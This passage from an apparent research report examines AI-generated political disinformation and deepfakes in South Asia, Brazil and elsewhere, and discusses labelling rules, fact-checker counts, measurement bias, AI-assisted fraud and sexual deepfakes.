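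Abrar and Islam (2026) traced this change for Dismislab in *How political attacks in Narail portrayed as widespread communal violence*, using 1,130 posts by 981 accounts on Facebook, X and YouTube. The earliest post they found, from 7:34 on the evening of the attack, already gave the figure of more than 200 houses. It came from an account whose owner claimed Awami League membership. Five seconds later, a former official of the party's banned student wing posted that Hindus were among the victims. Four in ten of the accounts that posted before dawn had pro-Awami League profiles.

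Indian news outlets took up the story the next morning, especially the claim about Hindu homes. Accounts in India made up only 13% of the sample and 14% of the posts, but they drew 42% of the Facebook interactions and 56% of the YouTube views. The claims then entered Indian political debate and prompted demonstrations abroad. A shortage of journalists cannot explain the story's spread, because India has a large news industry and professional outlets gave the unverified story much of its audience.

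Very little of the story depended on AI. People could type its two central falsehoods, an inflated damage figure and a religious label, in a few seconds. Abrar and Islam found inflated damage figures in 638 posts and claims about attacks on minorities in 681. AI may have supplied some of the pictures. The district's police chief, quoted by Manab Zamin the day after the attack, said Awami League activists were spreading old footage and AI-made videos to damage the government's image. But the police had a reason to play down the violence, and houses had burned, so anyone who concluded that all the footage was fake would also have been misled.

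False stories about attacks on Hindus in Bangladesh have also used footage from India. Earlier in November, social media users shared a video of a burning Hindu festival structure with a false caption describing it as an attack in Bangladesh. Anika K (2026) established in *Video of Puja Pandal on Fire in West Bengal Falsely Claimed* that the fire was real but had happened in the Indian state of West Bengal.

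### From open use to unlabelled use in India

Indian politicians were ordering AI content before the general election of April to June 2024. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?* describes Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who made visual effects and cloned voices for films until politicians began asking him for campaign deepfakes. Some uses were open. The DMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, showed AI videos of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. Voters knew he was dead, so the videos used their affection for him without deceiving them about who was speaking.

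*'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (BusinessWorld) reports that most deceptive material in India's 2024 election was cheapfakes. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found only seven AI-made images or videos that year prominent enough to check, and AI content was also rare in Indian WhatsApp groups. Fact-checkers had prepared for more AI content by setting up a tipline for suspected deepfakes (World Economic Forum, 2024).

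AI content became more common in 2025. Alt News checked 39 AI items that year, and parties, politicians or news media had presented ten of them as real. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026), from a larger fact-checking organisation, describes a similar change. According to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*, 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks (20.5%) involved AI, more than double the share in 2024. Editors choose what to check, so growing interest in AI may account for part of the rise.

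By the state elections of 2025 and 2026, parties were both using AI and warning about it. Before the vote in Bihar in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told organisers from his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) to beware of opponents' use of AI. In February 2026, the party's branch in Assam posted an AI video of the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps, which many Muslims wear. The branch deleted the video after public criticism.

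The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* identified 19 AI videos linked to the elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu between January and April 2026. Neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Several came from official accounts of the BJP, Congress or the DMK. Some presented manifestos and welfare schemes, while others showed the Congress politician Gaurav Gogoi in a skullcap to suggest that he favoured Muslims over other people in Assam. The OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Used to Manipulate Voters in Kerala Elections* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, also lists the BJP, Congress and the Left as users of AI videos in Kerala.

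Rival parties all used AI, so its effect is hard to judge from the election results. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the DMK lost Tamil Nadu and the Left lost Kerala, while the BJP kept Assam and took West Bengal. BOOM found edited videos and recycled pictures as well as AI content around these votes. The distributors of the material had plainly changed since 2024. Official party accounts already have an audience, which a hidden network needs time to build.

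### Pakistan's 2024 election and the fighting of May 2025

In Pakistan's February 2024 election, Imran Khan was both a user and a target of AI voice cloning. His party campaigned with a synthetic version of his voice and later used it for a victory speech. Just before polling day, a fake clip had him announcing that the party would boycott the election. Khan was in prison and could not quickly appear on camera to deny it, and supporters used to hearing his authorised AI voice had less reason to be suspicious of another one. Candidates backed by the party still won more seats than any other group, so the fake evidently did not keep most of its supporters at home.

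In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir and India blamed Pakistan. False reports circulated that each country's forces had crossed into the other's territory. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, television channels spread such claims, as did social media users and YouTubers. War increases demand for news when reliable information is scarcest, and channels that wait for confirmation lose viewers to faster competitors.

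Much of the false footage from the conflict was old. The Indian government's press office (PIB) compiled a *List of Fact Checks since beginning of Operation Sindoor*, named after India's military operation. The list includes an old video that users shared as a missile strike on Delhi airport, and it rejects claims that Pakistan had captured a female Indian pilot. It is one government's account of the other side's falsehoods, so it cannot show which country's users spread more.

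Propagandists also used AI. In one deepfake, a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. AI fakes about the conflict continued after the fighting stopped. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Attributes Statements to Indian Home Minister* (2025) describes a clip from that September in which the minister, Amit Shah, seemed to criticise Modi over the operation. AI let propagandists invent a confession from a named official, which old footage can rarely supply, but the false reports of invasion and captured pilots did not require it.

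### India's 2026 rules on synthetic media

India tightened its rules for online platforms on 20 February 2026, shortly before the state elections. According to The Quint, the amended rules require platforms to label synthetic content clearly, embed a permanent identifier in it and use automated tools to detect it. Platforms must also warn users about legal penalties and, where required, give the authorities information about people who break the rules. Once a court or an authorised official orders the removal of unlawful content, a platform has three hours to comply, down from 36.

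The Election Commission separately told parties and candidates to mark AI campaign material with words such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content". The unlabelled party videos that The Quint found went against this guidance, although some of the 19 may have appeared before the new platform rules took effect.

The three-hour deadline has drawn the sharpest objections. Akash Karmakar, a lawyer, told Reuters that compliance was "practically impossible" because the rule gives platforms no time to consider an order. The government's published draft did not include the deadline, and the technology policy outlet MediaNama filed an information request to find out whether officials had consulted anyone about it. Free-speech advocates fear that platforms facing penalties will remove whatever an official names, including satire and accurate criticism, and leave users to contest the removal afterwards.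 The risk is greater during an election, when the government ordering removals also has candidates to protect. Slow removal also does harm, since a fake video of a candidate withdrawing that stays up for 36 hours may still be online when voting ends.

Labels would help most with content that viewers mistake for reality, such as the invented voters in Bangladesh. They would do little about the Assam shooting video, because hardly anyone thought the chief minister had fired at those photographs. The video was powerful because of its message about Muslims, which a label would not change. The labelling requirement also covers only synthetic media, so it does not apply to old footage of an explosion with a new caption or a typed claim that a mob has burned 200 Hindu homes.

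## What has AI manipulation looked like in Latin America?

Brazil's electoral court restricted AI campaign material in March 2026, and fact-checkers then counted more than 1,400 items of it before the presidential election in October. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the most frequent target of the fakes, finished behind Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in the first round on 4 October, according to la diaria's *IA, religión y apuestas* (2026). Lula won the runoff on 25 October. Flávio's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest during the campaign and took part in it as an AI avatar.

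### What Lupa's tracker counted

The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa ran VigIA, a live tracker of AI election posts. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) describes the agency's first results, from 16 to 26 August. Lupa collected 314 suspect items from social networks and messaging apps and confirmed that 282 used AI. Most of the 282 were deepfakes of real people.

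By early October the total had reached 920 AI items, of which Lupa classed 554 as deepfakes (Jornal de Brasília, *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa*, 2026). The deepfakes had appeared between 16 August and 28 September (Bezerra, *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, 2026). By the day before the runoff, the total was 1,423 (The Rio Times, *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts*, 2026).

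| Lupa's count, starting 16 August | AI items | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| To 26 August | 282 | 26 |
| To 28 September | 920 | 21 |
| To 24 October | 1,423 | 20 |

The daily average hardly changed after August, even as the vote approached. People may have posted AI content at a steady rate, or Lupa's staff may have been able to check only about 20 items a day.

In VigIA's first batch, 90% of the items used AI. But Lupa started with posts that already looked suspicious, so VigIA cannot show what share of all election content in Brazil used AI. Estimating that share would require a random sample that included ordinary posts. For private WhatsApp groups, only members could supply such a sample.

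The choice of platforms also affects the count. Facebook accounted for 202 of the early cases and Instagram for 62, with few from other services, even though a wave of AI campaign videos appeared on TikTok that August.

Much AI content never entered the tracker. Democracia em Xeque, another Brazilian monitoring project, found that politicians and their supporters were posting more than 400 AI items a day. *Políticos e apoiadores postam mais de 400 conteúdos por dia* (Caniato, 2026) reported this figure ten days before Lupa's count began. It is about 20 times VigIA's daily average, although many of those posts may have been harmless or properly labelled. Detection tools also often failed to identify AI content when Lupa and the São Paulo college FAAP studied at least 40 AI items that went viral between February and June, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation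 Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).

Even with these gaps, Lupa's 554 deepfakes in six weeks are more than twice the roughly 251 cases of deepfake disinformation that Van Damme reports worldwide for the 2024–25 election cycle. Part of the difference is probably due to growth in AI-made content. Fake content made with AI in Brazil rose by 308%, or roughly fourfold, between 2024 and 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026), which also draws on Lupa's data. But a global total also depends on which countries have someone tracking deepfakes.

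### Invented voters and false endorsements

*Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026), an investigation for the fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos, found that AI-generated TikTok videos of fictional Brazilian voters supporting candidates had drawn 7.4 million views by late August. In one video, a reporter asks several young people how they will vote. They all answer Lula, and their reasons include better opportunities and his help for "people like us". In another, an elderly woman says she will vote for Flávio Bolsonaro because Brazil needs real renewal in politics.

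Supporters of Bangladeshi parties had used the same format a year earlier, and the 70 videos Dismislab reviewed there drew about three times as many views. The TikTok clips would have reached fewer than 5% of Brazil's more than 150 million registered voters even if every view had come from a different voter. But a quotation from an invented voter is harder to refute than one falsely attributed to a politician, because no real person can come forward to deny it.

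In Brazil's election campaign, AI was most often used to fake endorsements of one candidate or the other, according to *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), by the Mexican fact-checking outlet Verificado. These deepfakes drew millions of views. *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) reports that supporters on both sides also circulated AI avatars posing as political analysts and deepfakes of journalists. A fake journalist makes a message look neutral, which a party's own account cannot do.

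Monitoring from before the campaign gives a less alarming picture. The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, analysed 413 political AI items posted between 1 January and 16 August, and classed 250 as satire meant to ridicule a politician and 163 as disinformation (Balduino, 2026, *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório*). If VigIA's 1,423 items divided the same way, about 560 would be disinformation. The real proportion could be higher, since campaigns have more reason to deceive as a vote approaches. Some clips are also both satire and disinformation, as the fake Trump endorsements in South Africa were.

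A second Aos Fatos investigation, *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis* (Bortolon, 2026), found a more organised operation, a network of AI content farms whose posts supported the Bolsonaro family and attacked Brazil's Supreme Court. Its 255 profiles published more than a thousand posts and collected 58 million views, partly through collaborations that widened the posts' reach. Unlike the Rwandan network, the Brazilian one clearly had an audience. It also backed the opposition, whereas many of the African networks backed governments.

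### The AI version of Jair Bolsonaro

The courts had barred Jair Bolsonaro from communicating with the public. On 25 July, at the national convention of his Liberal Party (PL), organisers played a video in which an AI version of him endorsed his son. The avatar began by saying it was "a simulation of my image and my voice" (Correio Braziliense, 2026).

Lula's coalition complained to the electoral court that the video still broke the rules on synthetic content used to influence voters. Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign replied that a clearly labelled simulation is not a deepfake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*, finds this argument difficult to dismiss if the test is whether viewers are deceived. Kássio Nunes Marques, the electoral court's president, had suggested that AI campaign material can be acceptable when it causes no harm, but Alexandre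 de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, warned that the technology could breach the terms of the house arrest and contribute to disinformation.

By the DeepMind definitions, the avatar did not deceive anyone who heard the notice. In this respect it resembled the DMK's videos of its dead leader in India. But anyone can remove the notice by trimming the first few seconds before forwarding the clip. The video also let a man under a communication ban campaign with his own face and voice, which would be objectionable even if every viewer understood how the party had made it.

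### What the electoral court's rules require

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes, so it could act without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. It introduced labelling requirements before the 2024 municipal elections and added restrictions in March 2026. For the 2026 campaign, the main rules worked as follows:

1. A candidate or party that uses AI in its material must tell voters.
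2. Nobody may use a deepfake in electoral propaganda. Balduino gives the definition as realistic AI content that reproduces or alters the image, voice or statements of a living, dead or fictitious person.
3. Chatbots may not rank, recommend or favour candidates, under the resolution described in ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026).
4. Courts can hold internet companies liable if they fail to remove fake profiles and illegal posts.

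The court's 2024 rules made platforms liable if they did not "immediately" remove certain material, including AI content that broke the labelling rules. This leaves more of the judgement to the platform than India's three-hour limit, which starts only with an official order. On 1 September 2026 the TSE also considered a ban on publishing or promoting new synthetic political content immediately before and after voting.

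The deepfake definition that Balduino reported in mid-September includes the word "fictitious", so it covers TikTok voters such as the invented grandmother. The March restrictions, as A Crítica describes them, apply to the image and voice of candidates and public figures, which would leave her out. The September definition also makes no exception for labelled content, which weakens the Bolsonaro campaign's argument for its avatar.

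The chatbot rule covers what AI says in conversation, while the other rules cover content made with AI. ITS Rio, a technology research institute, checks whether companies comply by asking chatbots whom to vote for. It ran the test in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The rule is easy to apply to that question, but harder to apply when a user lists her views on taxes and crime and asks which candidate shares them, because an accurate answer may amount to a recommendation.

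### How far people obeyed the rules

Only 371 of the first 920 items in VigIA, about 40%, carried a notice that AI had made or altered them, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). By 24 October, 46% of all 1,423 items were labelled. These figures imply that about 56% of the items added in the last four weeks had a label, compared with 40% of the earlier ones. Labelling may have improved under pressure from the court and the press. If Lupa updated its older entries, late labels on existing posts could explain some of the change.

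Politicians were among those who ignored the rules. In the first 11 days of the campaign, Lupa found 37 unlabelled AI items on official accounts. Cristina Tardáguila, the agency's founder, pointed out that candidates and parties, unlike anonymous users, have an explicit duty to inform voters. Before the campaign, the Observatório had attributed 28 improper AI posts to the PL, four to Lula's Workers' Party (PT) and two to a third party. Flávio Bolsonaro had personally shared 13. Democracia em Xeque, which counted all AI content whether proper or not, ranked the PL and the PT as the heaviest users, so the two parties seem to differ more in how they used AI than in how much.

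Anonymous users posted most of the material that the Observatório considered false or improperly unlabelled. Ordinary users were also responsible for a large share of VigIA's 920 items, according to Portal iG's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026). A court can quickly identify the candidate behind an official account, but tracing an anonymous user may take until after the election.

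Some of the 554 deepfakes may not have violated the ban, which covers electoral propaganda. A judge might decide, for example, that a joke shared by a private citizen falls outside it. Even so, deepfakes made up most of the AI content that Lupa recorded, although parties and supporters had known about the ban for months.

### The election result and the dispute over it

Lula appeared in 115 of the fakes in Lupa's first batch, and Flávio Bolsonaro in 56. The Observatório's earlier figures were 112 and 57. A sitting president is an obvious target, so the two-to-one ratio does not necessarily reflect a coordinated campaign. Lula's victory does not prove that the fakes had no effect, just as the BNP's victory did not prove it in Bangladesh.

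The main dispute over the runoff began with a real event, a Supreme Court justice's decision to keep polling stations open for two extra hours after reports of transport failures in several cities. Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to annul the vote, and US President Donald Trump called the election rigged. Capoccia notes that Bolsonaro's own team had also asked for longer voting hours, because of heavy rain. Some lawyers told the BBC that the extension lacked a legal basis, so the complaint was not entirely made up, but judges on both courts ruled out an annulment. Bolsonaro's party accepted the defeat.

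An AI label could not have helped voters judge that argument. The dispute fits a pattern described in Lupa's July report on ten years of Brazilian election disinformation. Campaigns increasingly distort true material through omission, exaggeration and selective cuts instead of lying outright, according to O Popular's *Só um terço das falas de políticos checadas se mostram verdadeiras*.

### Ecuador, Argentina, Colombia and Peru

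Ecuador had much weaker defences when it re-elected President Daniel Noboa in April 2025. Van Damme describes AI-generated content there as one part of a wider information war that violence, corruption and bots intensified. In January 2024, gang members stormed a television studio in Guayaquil during a live news programme and threatened the staff with guns and grenades. Journalists who work under such threats have good reason not to investigate who is behind a smear. Ecuador's judiciary is also weak, and its oversight agencies lack the capacity to investigate, so a ban like Brazil's would be hard to enforce.

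Van Damme reports that 83.6% of Ecuadorians are online and 75% use social media, both well above the Namibian figures, so limited internet access gives them little protection from manipulation. The claim about uneven exposure implies that manipulation will do the most harm in places like Ecuador, where it can reach many people and efforts to correct it are weak. But Ecuador has violence, corruption, weak courts and heavy social media use together, so its experience alone cannot show which of them matters most, or how much AI added to the harm.

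In Argentina, fake AI videos appeared on X on the eve of the May 2025 Buenos Aires city election, leaving hardly any time to correct them. They showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn and asking her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. The city's electoral court ordered X to take the videos down. Adorni won and Lospennato came third, but the result doesn't measure how many of her supporters the videos misled. The method was the same as in the two Bangladeshi constituencies where fakes showed candidates withdrawing on election day.

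Colombia and Peru also elected presidents in 2026. Brazil's figures cannot be used to estimate the number of fakes in either country, because they depend on Lupa's methods and staff as well as on what Brazilians posted.

### Does Brazil fit the claim about uneven exposure?

Only one of the three proposed causes of uneven exposure, private messaging, clearly applies to Brazil. Portuguese is not a low-resource language, and although trust in the media is low, the country's fact-checkers are unusually capable. One of them, Lupa, ran a live tracker during a national campaign. Earlier that year, it published a review of 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages, which Ferreira (2026) describes in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*.

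AI fakes were plentiful in Brazil despite its relatively strong institutions, so weak institutions are not necessary to attract attempts at manipulation. A large electorate, a bitter contest and cheap video tools appear to be enough. Brazil's count is also high partly because its fact-checkers document the fakes.

Strong institutions could still reduce the harm from each fake, a more careful version of the claim that Brazil does not contradict. Van Damme similarly argues that media freedom, trust in electoral institutions and civil society matter more than how technically advanced a deepfake is. To test this in Brazil, researchers would need to know how many people who saw a fake also saw and believed the correction, which a count of posts does not measure.

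The count also does not show how much WhatsApp contributed. Most of the early cases came from Facebook, but fact-checkers can search public posts there themselves, which they cannot do in private WhatsApp groups.

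## Is AI manipulation more common in poorer countries than in richer ones?

No reliable count shows that AI manipulation is more common in poorer countries. Political fakes appear in most countries that hold competitive elections, and AI accounts for a similar share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers record in Europe and South Asia. Fraud probably takes more money from rich countries, though a small loss can hurt a poor household more. Making a sexual deepfake requires only a photograph and a widely available tool, so national income may have little to do with where people make them. All these comparisons rely on records that are much more complete for some countries than for others.

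### Counting political fakes across countries

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025), a scientific body, produced one of the widest counts. It used news reports to list political uses of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and found at least one incident in 80% of them. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), a Hodges' Model blog post that quotes the panel's technical paper, gives the total as 215 incidents, or about four per country.

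The 80% includes any country with at least one incident, so it does not distinguish a country with one fake endorsement from a country with hundreds. Not all the incidents were manipulation. The panel classed 69% as harmful, and Van Damme reports that 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, including some that helped campaigns reach voters or made material more accessible.

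Lupa, the agency behind Brazil's election tracker, counted by language instead of country. According to Ferreira, the 1,294 fact-checks it counted came from Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search tool for published fact-checks. English accounted for 427, Spanish for 198 and Portuguese for 111. An English fact-check may come from Nigeria or the United States, so the figures can't be divided into richer and poorer countries. The total per year rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, with another 205 by March 2026.

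Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, covers manipulation of all kinds. Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* assessed 72 countries on 21 indicators, and the indicator for online manipulation by governments and other powerful actors had worsened more than any other over 15 years. About 70% of the world's internet users lived in countries where the authorities had deployed pro-government commentators, many of whom need no AI.

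Freedom House reported that people had used generative AI to distort political or social information in at least 16 countries between June 2022 and May 2023, according to Context's *AI supercharges disinformation and censorship, report warns*. The latest edition of the report, introduced in Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), has no equivalent figure. It also covers only 38 countries, because Freedom House paused its work on the other 34.

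Income may also be the wrong way to divide countries. Over 15 years, internet freedom fell most in Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela. Their incomes differ widely, but Freedom House says all five governments tightened control of the internet when people challenged their rule. A government that wants to suppress such challenges has a reason to manipulate public opinion whether its citizens are rich or poor.

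### AI's share of what fact-checkers find

Comparing AI's share of the falsehoods found in each country, instead of the number of AI fakes, partly corrects for differences in fact-checking, because more fact-checkers find more AI fakes and more other falsehoods. Sam Stockwell studies AI and elections at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. He said that AI tools produced only about 4–5% of disinformation in the 2024 European elections, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

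That share is now out of date. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys fact-checking organisations across the European Union and Norway every month. Its *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026) recorded a new high of 16% in December 2025, and its *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) put the share at 15% in June 2026. These figures can be roughly compared with those from India and Bangladesh.

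| Fact-checkers | Period | Fact-checks involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMO network, EU and Norway | December 2025 | 252 of 1,605 | 16% |
| EDMO network, EU and Norway | June 2026 | 210 of 1,361 | 15% |
| BOOM, India | 2025 | 219 of 1,067 | 21% |
| Nine organisations, Bangladesh | 11 December 2025 to 20 February 2026 | 150 of 1,185 | 13% |

AI's share of falsehoods in Europe falls between its shares in India and Bangladesh, so these figures don't support the idea that AI plays a much larger part in falsehoods in poorer countries. But the Bangladeshi figure covers only political falsehoods during an election, while the others cover all subjects. Also, if one country had twice as many falsehoods of every kind as another, it would have twice as many AI falsehoods, but AI's share would be the same in both.

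The European share also changes for reasons unrelated to politics. It rose by four percentage points between May and June 2026, which EDMO thinks was probably because of a trend for AI videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. Which organisations contribute data also varies. EDMO's coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network had 55 organisations in the EU and Norway, but only 32 contributed to the June figures.

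### Cases in richer and closely watched countries

The largest figure comes from Taiwan, a rich democracy. Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* cites press reports from early 2025 that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had found over half a million posts with links to China that were either made with AI or manipulated. That is more than 2,000 times the IPIE total for 50 countries, mainly because the bureau counted posts and the panel counted incidents that reached the news. The bureau's job is also to look for Chinese operations, and some of the manipulated posts may have been altered without AI.

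*Generative Propaganda* is an interview study of fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and of both people who counter propaganda and creators of political content in India. It found that in both places, one rich and one poorer, deception was neither the main motive for using AI in propaganda nor the main way it had an effect. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to lower their legal risk. However, the creators interviewed have reasons to present their work as honest.

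Britain has many political fakes as well. Politics featured in 71 of the 112 Full Fact articles that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, and the most common political format was an AI video of a prominent figure announcing a nonexistent policy. People in Britain saw the items in the sample tens of millions of times.

Moldova, one of Europe's poorer countries, faced a Russian campaign before its parliamentary election in September 2025. Euronews reported that the operators built websites imitating Western news outlets and used AI bots to fill comment sections with attacks on the EU and the governing pro-European party. They also paid "engagement farms" in Africa to promote the material. Part of this campaign would be counted under Africa rather than Europe if incidents were listed by the location of the accounts instead of by target.

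Van Damme cites Germany and Singapore as countries with strong defences. She credits Germany's fact-checkers, together with the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, with reducing the risk from synthetic media. But Germany held its federal election in February 2025, before the AI Act's labelling duties applied, so those duties can't explain what happened in that vote. Singapore has some of the world's most advanced rules on deepfakes, but Van Damme warns that heavy state control limits debate and can turn regulation of disinformation into censorship. A low count of fakes in Singapore could therefore reflect effective rules or people's reluctance to post political material.

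Foreign disinformation operations still target the United States, but the government is doing less to detect them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes a pro-Russian group that imitates news organisations such as ABC and Politico and is experimenting with AI. The FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency have all cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about such operations. If recorded cases in the United States now fall, it could be because there are fewer investigators.

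### Why the counts mislead

Fact-checkers are spread very unevenly. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at an American university, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). The United States had 61 at the end of 2025, while India, with more than four times the population, has about two dozen. The lab's previous census gave Europe 139 projects at the end of 2024, Africa 66 or 67, and South America 38 or 39.

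Europe has about half as many people as Africa, so it had roughly four times as many projects per person. If every project found the same number of fakes, Europe would record about four times as many per person as Africa, even if fakes were equally common in both.

Fact-checking projects also differ in funding and safety. The International Fact-Checking Network (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. According to Ryan, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and about 30% had faced pressure or interference from the authorities. Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, fled the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over an article about a 1982 airport bombing. In a country with only one or two fact-checkers, losing one can remove most of the record of manipulation there.

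Databases can omit cases that fact-checkers have already published. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* used broad search terms to query Google's fact-check index, the same kind of source that Lupa used. It collected 2,189 claims on all subjects, only one of which came from Africa Check, a leading African fact-checking organisation. The index includes only articles that publishers have tagged in a particular format, and broad searches may miss some of those, so the low count is better evidence of the index's limits than of conditions in Africa.

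The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload emails its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Each published correction shows the fake to more people and adds to the number of recorded cases. This probably raises the count most where many fact-checkers can answer the emails.

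A language can also look unusually affected by AI manipulation because one country has active fact-checkers. Tech Policy Press' *New Analysis Reveals Scope of Fake News Referencing or Produced by AI* (2024) found that Portuguese ranked fourth among languages for AI-related fact-checks, although it is the ninth most spoken. Seven of the nine outlets that published the Portuguese-language checks were Brazilian.

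Fact-checkers are better at finding AI videos than AI writing, because text has no visual flaws such as strange hands or mismatched lips. *Beyond Speculation* (2025) therefore used software that detects machine-written text to test existing collections of disinformation in several languages, and found that the amount of machine-written text was growing. Such software makes mistakes, but the result suggests that counts of fact-checks miss a lot of AI text. Those counts also miss most material in private messages.

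Academic research has a similar bias. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2025 systematic review by Grub and Humprecht as evidence that American events dominate English-language studies. Surveys of experts do not correct for this bias. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 specialists, 91% of whom were in Europe or North America, so the answers mainly reflect what specialists there have seen and worry about.

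Suppose that 1,000 AI fakes circulate in a richer country and 1,500 in a poorer country with the same population. If more of the poorer country's fakes circulate in private groups, and its fact-checkers have fewer staff and weaker detection tools, it may record fewer fakes than the richer country even though more circulate there.

| Stage | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| AI fakes in circulation | 1,000 | 1,500 |
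| Fakes posted publicly | 600 (60%) | 600 (40%) |
| Public fakes that fact-checkers examine | 300 (50%) | 120 (20%) |
| Examined fakes that they confirm as AI and record | 240 (80%) | 60 (50%) |

The poorer country has 50% more fakes than the richer one, but the richer country records four times as many because its investigators find 24% of all fakes, compared with 4% in the poorer country. A country with fewer recorded fakes has more in total whenever its detection rate is lower by a larger factor than its recorded count, as it is here (sixfold versus fourfold).

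If fact-checkers in the poorer country had detected 8% of fakes, they would have recorded 120, and the threefold difference in detection would still have been larger than the twofold difference in the records. But if only 500 fakes had circulated in the poorer country, the richer country's higher count would have given the right ranking. The published counts look the same in both situations, and finding the true detection rate would require a list of the fakes that investigators missed.

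### Where fraud does most damage

Fact-checks are a poor measure of AI-assisted fraud. A fact-checker may examine a scam that uses a famous face, such as the fake investment video of Namibia's president. But a victim who sends money after a phone call from a cloned voice is more likely to contact a bank or the police, or to tell nobody. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues list financial loss from scams as one of eight fields of potential harm from AI fakes in Britain, but their sample cannot show how much money British victims lost or whether Britain loses more than other countries.

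Criminals have more incentive to target rich people, because a cloned voice costs about the same to produce for any victim but earns more from someone with savings, a high credit limit and a bank that transfers money instantly. Richer countries therefore probably lose more money in total. But AI translation may expose speakers of smaller languages to more fraud, because foreign criminals previously had to hire someone who spoke the language convincingly. Both points are inferences from how fraud works, and they suggest different answers about which countries are more exposed.

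Total losses are also a poor measure of hardship. Suppose a household with an annual income of $50,000 loses $5,000, and another with an income of $2,000 loses $500. The first loss adds ten times as much to a national total. But the second takes a larger share of income, 25% rather than 10%, and is more likely to mean unpaid rent or a child leaving school.

How much fraud harms its victims depends partly on banking rules, which are not among the three proposed causes of uneven exposure (weak media, thin moderation and private messaging). In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Where no such rule exists, a family can lose its savings to the same deception.

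Police statistics could improve the comparison only if they separated AI-assisted fraud from other fraud, and if victims in different countries were about equally willing to report it. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice on the phone was synthetic. Police records may also list people as offenders who deceived nobody. Vesteinsson describes a law in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí that bans AI impersonation and intentional AI disinformation. In May 2026 the authorities used it to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the state's governor of corruption. The governor said the video was made with AI.

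### Where people make and suffer from sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake intimate image or video of a real person, usually made without consent. It is manipulation when somebody uses it to convince voters that a candidate behaved disgracefully, or to frighten the person shown into paying money or sending real images. A deepfake that only humiliates the person shown may not be manipulation, since it can do that even when every viewer knows it is fake.

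Weak newsrooms and low trust in institutions do little to explain who makes these images. A schoolboy can take a classmate's photograph from social media as easily in a rich country as in a poor one. Making an image mainly requires a picture and access to a tool, so the number of victims probably grows as phones and image generators spread. Fewer women in the least connected communities have photographs online, which may give women there some protection for now.

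Recent public action in rich countries shows that their protections were incomplete. Vesteinsson reports that in February 2026 Britain extended its law against creating or commissioning non-consensual intimate images to cover AI tools. British authorities also began investigating Grok, the AI service on X, after the platform failed to remove such images, including child abuse material. US rules requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images took effect in May 2026.

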